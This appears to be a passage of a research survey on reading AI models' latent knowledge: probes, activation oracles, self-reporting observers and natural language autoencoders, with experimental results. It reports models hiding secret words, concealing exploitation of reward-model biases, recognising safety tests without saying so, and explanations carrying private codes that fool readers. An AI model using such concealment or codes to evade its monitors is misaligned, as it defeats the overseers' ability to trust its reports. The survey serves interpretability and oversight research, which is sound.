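Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that nothing in this loss is specific to truth. A probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the question mentions one, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and if it doesn't, the probe does the reverse.

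This shows that such a probe would score perfectly, but a linear probe might not be able to compute its output from real activations, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to movie reviews, the probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by sentiment. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, a probe could end up predicting her opinion. The beliefs of a person watching the vault's footage would be just as consistent as the truth, so CCS would not favor the direct translator over the human simulator.

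### Readers that work out the answer themselves

A more powerful translator can find facts that a linear probe would miss, but it may also compute an answer itself rather than read it from the model. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained did this with random networks.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network can't represent these labels, so a reader can get them right only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define a reader's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the first layer of an early language model called ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech about 97% of the time. The linear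 probe's selectivity was 26 points, but the neural network's was only 4.5, because it also got about 93% of the random labels right. The neural network's high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Control tasks detect memorization, but a reader may also bring knowledge of its own. This became a serious concern when researchers began to use language models as readers, because a language model can answer many questions about a text without another model's activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the approach by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) to answer questions about activations. Such a reader can take any question in plain language, whereas a probe answers only the question it was trained on.

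Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this matters. They asked for facts such as a country's currency, using Llama-3.1-8B as both the model under study and the starting point for the reader. The trained reader was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of the same model given the original text and no activations. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. For most kinds of fact, answering from this reconstruction worked about as well as using the reader. A reader can therefore succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the input and answering from that. This is direct reasoning in the terms used for the vault.

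To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the model under study on those people's biographies. When the details matched the stereotypes for a person's name, the reader named the country of origin 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the details, and to zero when the details themselves were made up.

They also tried the reverse, giving the made-up biographies to the reader but not to the model under study. The reader now gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, although the activations couldn't have contained them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains some of this, but probably not the higher scores. In a related test where both models had learned the biographies, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so these facts may be hard for any method to read.

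### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers of this kind on a wider range of questions to see whether these would learn a general skill. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study. For the three openly available models they used, training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the copy. The oracle's prompt names the layer the activations come from, then gives one placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

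The activations enter after the oracle's second layer. At each placeholder, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation at that point, v is the activation from the model under study, and the double bars stand for length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 and adds it to h. The oracle thus gets the direction of v but not its length, and it can take activations from different layers without any further adjustment. Earlier work had replaced h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at this layer, activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

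The training set has about a million examples, or 65 million tokens.

| Task | What the oracle has to answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | Which words come just before or just after the passage that the activations come from | 600,000 |
| Classification | Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true or which tense a sentence is in | 336,000 |
| System prompts | Questions about the instructions an assistant is following, such as what tone it should take | 64,000 |

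Context prediction needs no human labels because the text supplies the answers, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. Most of the classification examples use a single activation, because the oracle could reconstruct the text from a longer sequence of activations.

Training took about 10 hours for Qwen3-8B and 12 hours for Gemma-2-9B on one H100, a data-center chip. Llama-3.3-70B took 90 chip-hours on the newer H200. The fourth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained somewhat differently, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the other models' scores. Its oracle took activations from one middle layer, those activations replaced the oracle's own, and training changed all of the oracle's weights.

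Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on activations from models fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles had been trained only on the original models. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, versions of Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. It also beat the earlier internal methods at identifying which gender a model had assumed its user was. But on one of these three tasks, having the model continue a message that begins "The secret is" worked better than the oracle, without using any activations.

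The oracles could also partly reveal what a model had been fine-tuned on. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, mixed with ordinary conversations. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless request for a joke, then gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations. An AI investigator used the oracle's descriptions to guess what had changed. It scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. An existing method that needed separate tuning for each task did equally well.

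On a version of the test with invented people and shuffled details, the oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The prompt contained only a name, so text inversion can't explain the improvement.

More varied training also helped. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mix that included context prediction did better on most tests than one without it, and training on the full million examples did better still.

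### Vague answers and misplaced confidence

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle about a model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. An AI judge classed 49.4% of its answers as vague or generic. When they asked why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, about 5% of the answers were specific and correct and contained information that another language model couldn't infer from the preceding text.

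Jakkli and colleagues also looked for cases where identical words came with different internal states. They gave a model either a complete problem, such as one that states a pool's length and width, or an incomplete version that states only the pool's area. They found 54 neutral snippets, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions, and asked the oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

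Yet the oracles sometimes detect more than the text shows. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" signal to a model's activations, a language model that read the output did not detect the change, but the oracle did.

Some apparent failures come from how researchers score the answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) noticed that oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. Because of this, one oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, on a test of whether a model was just agreeing with its user. But the oracle usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was right. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and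 colleagues also used AUROC in their own test of agreement with users and got only 0.60.

Bauer and colleagues suspected that the training questions encouraged vague answers, because many had answers that were hard to find in the activations. They had a language model split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part whose answers were hard to guess from the text of the first part but could plausibly be read from the model's activations on it. Replacing the old question-and-answer data with these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With several other changes, including reading five neighboring layers at once, the score reached 0.435. The oracle still frequently made things up. Further training on a few narrow tasks never made it better at them than a simple linear probe, so a probe may be the better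 choice when the question is fixed in advance.

Even if users can't prevent an oracle's wrong answers, it would help to recognize them. Torrielli and colleagues compared three ways to measure an oracle's confidence, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. In the first, they asked the oracle to state its confidence as a number. In the second, they sampled 20 answers and counted how many agreed. In the third, called forced choice, they gave the oracle the list of words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The AUROC columns show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones.

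| Model under study | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle chose the right word under forced choice, so it had picked up more from the activations than its free answer showed.

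Forced choice requires a list that contains the right answer, which someone looking for an unknown secret doesn't have. An alternative that needs no list is to sample the oracle several times and check whether its answers agree. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, which discarded about four-fifths of the answers but raised accuracy from 47% to 94%. However, an oracle that had learned to imitate people would also give consistent answers.

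### Blind spots

In these tests, the oracles learned from an ordinary model and then examined an altered copy of it. But an owner who wants to question a predictor may have no earlier version without the hidden trait. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles directly on models that were hiding a word. These oracles often became worse at finding their own model's secret while still finding others. In the clearest case, oracles trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still detect the word inside the oracle, so it had received the information but didn't report it.

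Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in August 2026 with two other traits, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on military submarines. An oracle trained on the model that preferred Italian food tended to miss that preference, even in models that had acquired it differently, but it detected the submarine fixation. The oracle trained on the submarine model tended to miss the submarine fixation but detected the food preference.

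Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. An activation has roughly three parts: an average that is always there, a part that depends on the current text, and a part that comes from the trait. The training questions are about the current text. If the trait is present in every training example and no answer mentions it, the oracle learns to ignore it, just as it ignores the average. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof, and their models had the trait at full strength, which is the worst case. But the same thing could happen with anything a predictor always represents and nobody asks about in training.

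### Training a model to report on itself

A developer could also train the model under study to answer questions about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", an extra role in a conversation alongside the user and the assistant. The observer and the assistant are the same network, so the observer can use everything the assistant computed as well as the full text.

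The researchers trained an observer on Qwen3.6-27B with two kinds of question. In the first, the observer sees a user's message and predicts something about the assistant's reply, and the researchers check the prediction against actual replies. In the second, the researchers instruct the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer has to explain the resulting behavior without seeing the instruction. Additional training keeps the assistant's behavior close to what it was before.

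The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on misbehavior it hadn't trained on, including flattering users, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code. An activation oracle scored 0.796, a more capable outside model that read the transcript scored 0.828, and asking the assistant directly scored 0.776. Training the assistant to be honest in general gave 0.864.

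To test whether sharing a network with the assistant helped, the researchers trained two larger outside models on the same questions and answers. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer does use the assistant's internal state. But they also scored well below the outside model that had no such training. Learning from another model's answers may have made them worse monitors, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of sharing a network.

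Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant directly about its behavior, its AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They aren't sure why. An assistant that learned to deceive might also make the observer deceptive. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since this could teach it to evade the observer.

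The study covers one model and only yes-or-no judgements, and the test for cheating had 40 cases. It also does not establish whether the observer describes internal states or has only learned to predict the assistant's behavior. That difference is crucial for the vault, because an observer rewarded for predicting what the camera will show could be right every time without ever reporting that the diamond is gone.

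### From answerable questions to unanswerable ones

Researchers could check the answers in all these experiments, and they hope the skill carries over to questions that nobody can check. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model on many experiments on another model, rewarding it on tasks with verified answers, and then asking it questions such as whether the other model has an objective it wouldn't reveal.

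The secret-word tests give some support to this hope. Without the activations, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 1 time in 20. All four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested did much better. An oracle trained on answers that are plain from the text can therefore learn to report something that isn't in the text.

But the secrets were everyday words such as "moon". The oracle had predicted words from activations hundreds of thousands of times during training, so it had many chances to learn how the model represents the moon. The test therefore used familiar concepts that had got into the activations in a new way.

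The same kind of transfer would work for the vault if the predictor represents a stolen diamond the same way whether or not the camera shows the theft. A reader trained on visible thefts could then recognize hidden ones. If the predictor uses separate variables for undetectable thefts, no number of labels from visible ones will help. Training would then need a signal from the activations themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to get one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by turning an activation into text and rebuilding the activation from that text.

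## Training a translator by turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models that turn an activation into text and back. The first, the verbalizer, describes the activation in English. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it. Researchers can therefore train the pair on any activation without knowing the answer to any question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in May 2026. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

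### The round trip

Both halves start from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one of the tokens, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

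If h is the activation, z the explanation and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is 3 if the model is watching a vault and −3 if it is watching a shop window. The second is 1 if the diamond on display is real and −1 if it is fake. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0), and each activation's squared distance from it is 9 + 1 = 10. An explanation that mentions only the place lets the reconstructor guess (3, 0) or (−3, 0). The squared error is then always 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. (Fraser-Taliente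 and colleagues also scale every activation to length 1, which this example leaves out.)

These explanations score 0.9 without mentioning whether the diamond is real. If we looked only at vaults, the average activation would be (3, 0), the squared distance from it would be 1, and the same explanations would have an FVE of 0. Reporting whether the diamond is real would raise the score to 1 in both cases. The loss therefore rewards the verbalizer for reporting a hidden fact, unlike labels from people who can't see that fact. But the reward is small if the fact accounts for little of the variation in the activations.

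### From summaries to reinforcement learning

Training was unstable when it started from plain copies of the model. The verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

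Reinforcement learning then trained both halves together. At each step, the verbalizer wrote explanations for a batch of activations. The reconstructor was adjusted to bring its output closer to the true activations, while the verbalizer became more likely to write the explanations that led to small reconstruction errors. The FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and ended at 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, training on 16 H100 chips raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half.

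A drawback of the warm start is that Claude saw only the text, so its summaries contain what an outside reader would infer. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating such a reader, much like a human simulator. Only the second stage encourages it to report something the reader would miss.

### What the explanations revealed

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed rabbits to mice, "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. With a large enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house"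 became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the change might have just made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. But the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

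The explanations also helped to find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka, and long before the model began to answer in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations kept referring to the language the model would later use and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence for the explanations, because they led to a discovery that the researchers could check without relying on the activations.

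### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. To find out whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without mentioning it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations. In the destructive-coding test, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test.

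Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure rose when they pushed the model's activations toward those produced by a prompt saying the model is being tested, and fell when they pushed them in the opposite direction. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the measure stayed the same or fell for each evaluation.

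*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But that state need not be a belief about being tested, because a model that only detected that a text resembled an exam question could give the same results. The measure can also respond to the subject of a conversation. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

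### The audit benchmark

The audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers first trained it on made-up documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the single cause of the model's odd behavior.

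According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use a natural language autoencoder but not the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's own training texts didn't include the made-up documents, but its explanations sometimes named the Oxford study.

This does not prove that the study's name was in the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned from the documents and may have supplied the name itself. That hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter to one who wants to know what the model represented at a given moment. The tool also helped auditors who could search the data from every stage of training. Without it, they mostly looked in the later stages and missed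 the made-up documents. It gave no advantage to auditors who had only the pretraining data, where a search for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later tested latent knowledge more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written, wording each question in 32 ways. They then repeated the questions, showing the model only explanations of its activations at four to eight places in the text. For almost every wording, it did better with the explanations than with the text. Qwen3-8B therefore represented things about the authors that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so another model could infer these facts without the explanations.

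Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had similar success with models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They fed the verbalizer the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

### Confabulation

The same explanations contain many false statements. In the couplet experiment, one included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. A confabulation is a specific claim in a translation that nothing in the model's input or state supports.

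Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and check them against the source text. About 64% of the claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real collection of such records that the text didn't mention.

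They also ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect varied too much to tell whether any particular claim was true.

Because of these results, the researchers read the explanations for themes and give little weight to a detail unless it recurs at several tokens. They check what they can against the text and look for confirmation by another method before trusting a conclusion. In one test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the network supported this. Words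 about deception appeared only in the explanation for the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict, but not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

All these accuracy figures are for claims about the text. Claims about what a model thinks or intends could be more reliable or less so.

Other researchers have found the problem at least as serious in open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released. One AI judge used only the explanation to answer questions about the text, such as its topic, and to pick the text's true continuation from ten options. Another judge compared the explanation's claims with the text.

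| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column may overstate confabulation, because a correct claim about the model's own processing could also lack support in the text. But the table shows that an explanation can be very informative even when most of its claims lack that support.

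Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between the FVE and a combined index of these two problems ranged from 0.78 to 0.96.

### The 2022 proposal and its counterexample

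Training for accurate reconstruction doesn't remove false claims. The Alignment Research Center had described one way this could happen four years earlier, in its account of the prize contest. In the most common version of the proposal to make a reporter useful to a second model, that model had to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, which is almost exactly what a natural language autoencoder does. The hope was that honest answers would be the most useful, because a human simulator's answers wouldn't help the second model guess anything the observations don't show.

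In the counterexample, the reporter uses a private code, which can convey information through word choice or word order without changing what a sentence means. For example, the reporter could write "the room is quiet" when the diamond is real and "it is quiet in the room" when the diamond is fake. The second model would learn the code, but a person wouldn't notice it.

Contestants suggested removing such information from the answers, or asking only questions with a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. The harder version of the counterexample gets around both. A person who sees only the footage can't be sure of many things in the vault, so the reporter can give any story that fits the footage. Whenever the diamond is fake, it might report that a guard behind the camera has a blue coat. The answers are consistent and in plain English, but the coat is a signal and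 need not exist. Even the answer about tampering could be a signal for something else. The organizers thought this version made a substantial extra assumption, since such a code might be too hard to compute, so they gave prizes to proposals that only this version defeated.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect a code of this kind. Let σ be a rule that replaces every possible text with a different one and never gives two texts the same replacement. For example, it might exchange "real" and "fake" everywhere. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor first reverses the exchange, the result is

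AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The reconstructions and the FVE are the same as before. But someone who reads the new explanation as ordinary English will believe the fake diamond is real. In the example with two numbers, both pairs would have a perfect FVE of 1.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely instead on the warm start, which gets the verbalizer to write ordinary summaries, and on a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote then. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The length limit stops the verbalizer from copying out the whole input when the input is longer than the explanation, though it still quotes some sentences word for word.

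They looked for private codes by altering finished explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing an explanation, translating it into French or shuffling its points reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow over training. They saw little sign of a code, but think enough further training would probably produce one.

These tests can detect a code in the text's wording but not in its content. Paraphrasing or translating the sentence about the guard's blue coat would preserve its meaning, and therefore the signal.

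Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this second kind in a small artificial setting. The texts were stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in a template, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor relied on. One was about a detail that came later in the text than the activation, so it couldn't have described anything the model had processed. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the rate at which reconstruction depended on the coded details fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still helped.

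The evidence from real models is mixed. Denamganaï swapped explanations between the reconstructors for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's reconstructor was no worse than Qwen's at using Qwen's explanations to pick out true accounts of a conversation. But in some tests, Gemma's explanations worked better with Gemma's reconstructor than with Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's explanations relied partly on private conventions shared with its reconstructor.

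### High scores from wrong explanations

False statements can also get a high score without a private code. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed the summaries in the warm start for Qwen2.5-7B, first by adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each one. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor.

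They then asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. The table compares this run with an ordinary one.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two verbalizers were almost equally good for reconstruction, though one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even in its false summaries, which may explain much of the score. When Zhang and Turner kept only the paragraph of each ordinary summary that describes the last token, the FVE still reached 0.67. The false statements may also have been related to the text in ways the reconstructor could learn. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and Anthropic's autoencoder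 for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims at a lower FVE of 0.61, so the proportion of false claims may differ greatly between models. Neither comparison supports using the FVE to measure whether claims are true.

Dingeto tested individual claims in the text produced by the released Qwen autoencoder by changing one at a time, for example by replacing a name. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be there. The reconstruction score collapsed when the important words were hidden but not when the text was paraphrased, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the general subject. Many of the missing details were also hard for a probe to find in the activation, so the verbalizer may have been filling gaps in what it received.

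This resembles the diamond example, where naming the place was enough for an FVE of 0.9. In *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) kept the general subject the same and varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar would buy. For all three open models they tested, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately than always guessing their average would have.

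They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations from the problem statements, without any activations. The best of ten invented explanations led to as good a reconstruction as the real one. A verbalizer that recovered the problem from the activation and made up plausible reasoning could therefore score as well as one that reported the model's own reasoning. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma-3-27B's explanations mentioned its answer 84% of the time when the answer was correct, but singled it out from other candidates only 42% of the time. Only 16% contained anything like a coherent chain of reasoning.

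### Telling a true account from a similar false one

A translator's users need to tell true accounts from false ones that sound similar. Denamganaï tested this on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account, then changed one or two of its claims to produce false versions, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". An AI judge had to pick the true account. Denamganaï used the judge's score with mismatched evidence as a baseline and measured how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the judge closed.

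The judge closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the explanation, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account described. This fits the training objective, which rewards the verbalizer for making one activation recognizable but not for ruling out false descriptions.

A reader could answer these questions from the conversation alone, without a translator. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this in the activations of both models, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information.

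Bazzani and Mossing saw no improvement on a similar question about Qwen3-8B after the first 100 steps of training. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that, at least in two other models, the activations do contain this information and the verbalizer omits it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that none of the interpretability techniques it studied, including natural language autoencoders, helped an AI agent predict how a model would respond to edited prompts.

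### Changing what training rewards

More training of the same kind may not solve these problems. For about 100 steps in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, explanations became better at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. They then became worse at both, while reconstruction kept improving. Space in an explanation is limited, so information that helps the reconstructor can crowd out information that would help a person.

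Lek and colleagues identified a kind of information that the usual loss may not reward at all. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the explanation narrows it down to "east or west". The two remaining directions average to zero, as all four did. Any guess of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, so the explanation doesn't lower the loss even though it is true and informative.

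Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the copy could have come from either east or north, the description "east or west" earns a reward because it rules out north. In three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. However, it still rewards any description that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true.

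Dingeto instead proposes giving the model under study extra training that keeps chosen facts easy to read with a linear probe. The probe can then be used to check the verbalizer's statements about those facts. The method worked well in the artificial setting and partly in a small pretrained model, but developers have to choose the facts in advance.

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare explanations with the text before the activation and with several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Using it only for the last 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. The judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them.

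## Checking a translation on questions humans cannot answer

Developers usually test a model on labeled cases that it didn't see in training. Suppose the owner of the vault collects 3,000 such cases and the reporter gets every one right. If its true error rate were 0.1%, it would get all 3,000 right only about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The owner can therefore be 95% confident that the reporter makes fewer than about 1 error in 1,000 on cases of that kind.

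But people were able to label all 3,000 cases, so a human simulator would have got them right too. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(results if translator) / P(results if simulator)

Both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds stay the same. Another 3,000 cases would halve the bound on the error rate without changing the odds.

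Cases in which people are wrong are far more informative. Suppose an engineer who knows the vault well plants 20 cases that fool the people watching. A translator would get each one right with probability 90%, and a simulator with probability 10%. If the reporter gets 18 right and 2 wrong, the ratio is

(0.9 / 0.1)¹⁸ × (0.1 / 0.9)² = 9¹⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵

An owner who at first thought a simulator was a million times more likely than the translator would now be almost certain that the reporter was the translator.

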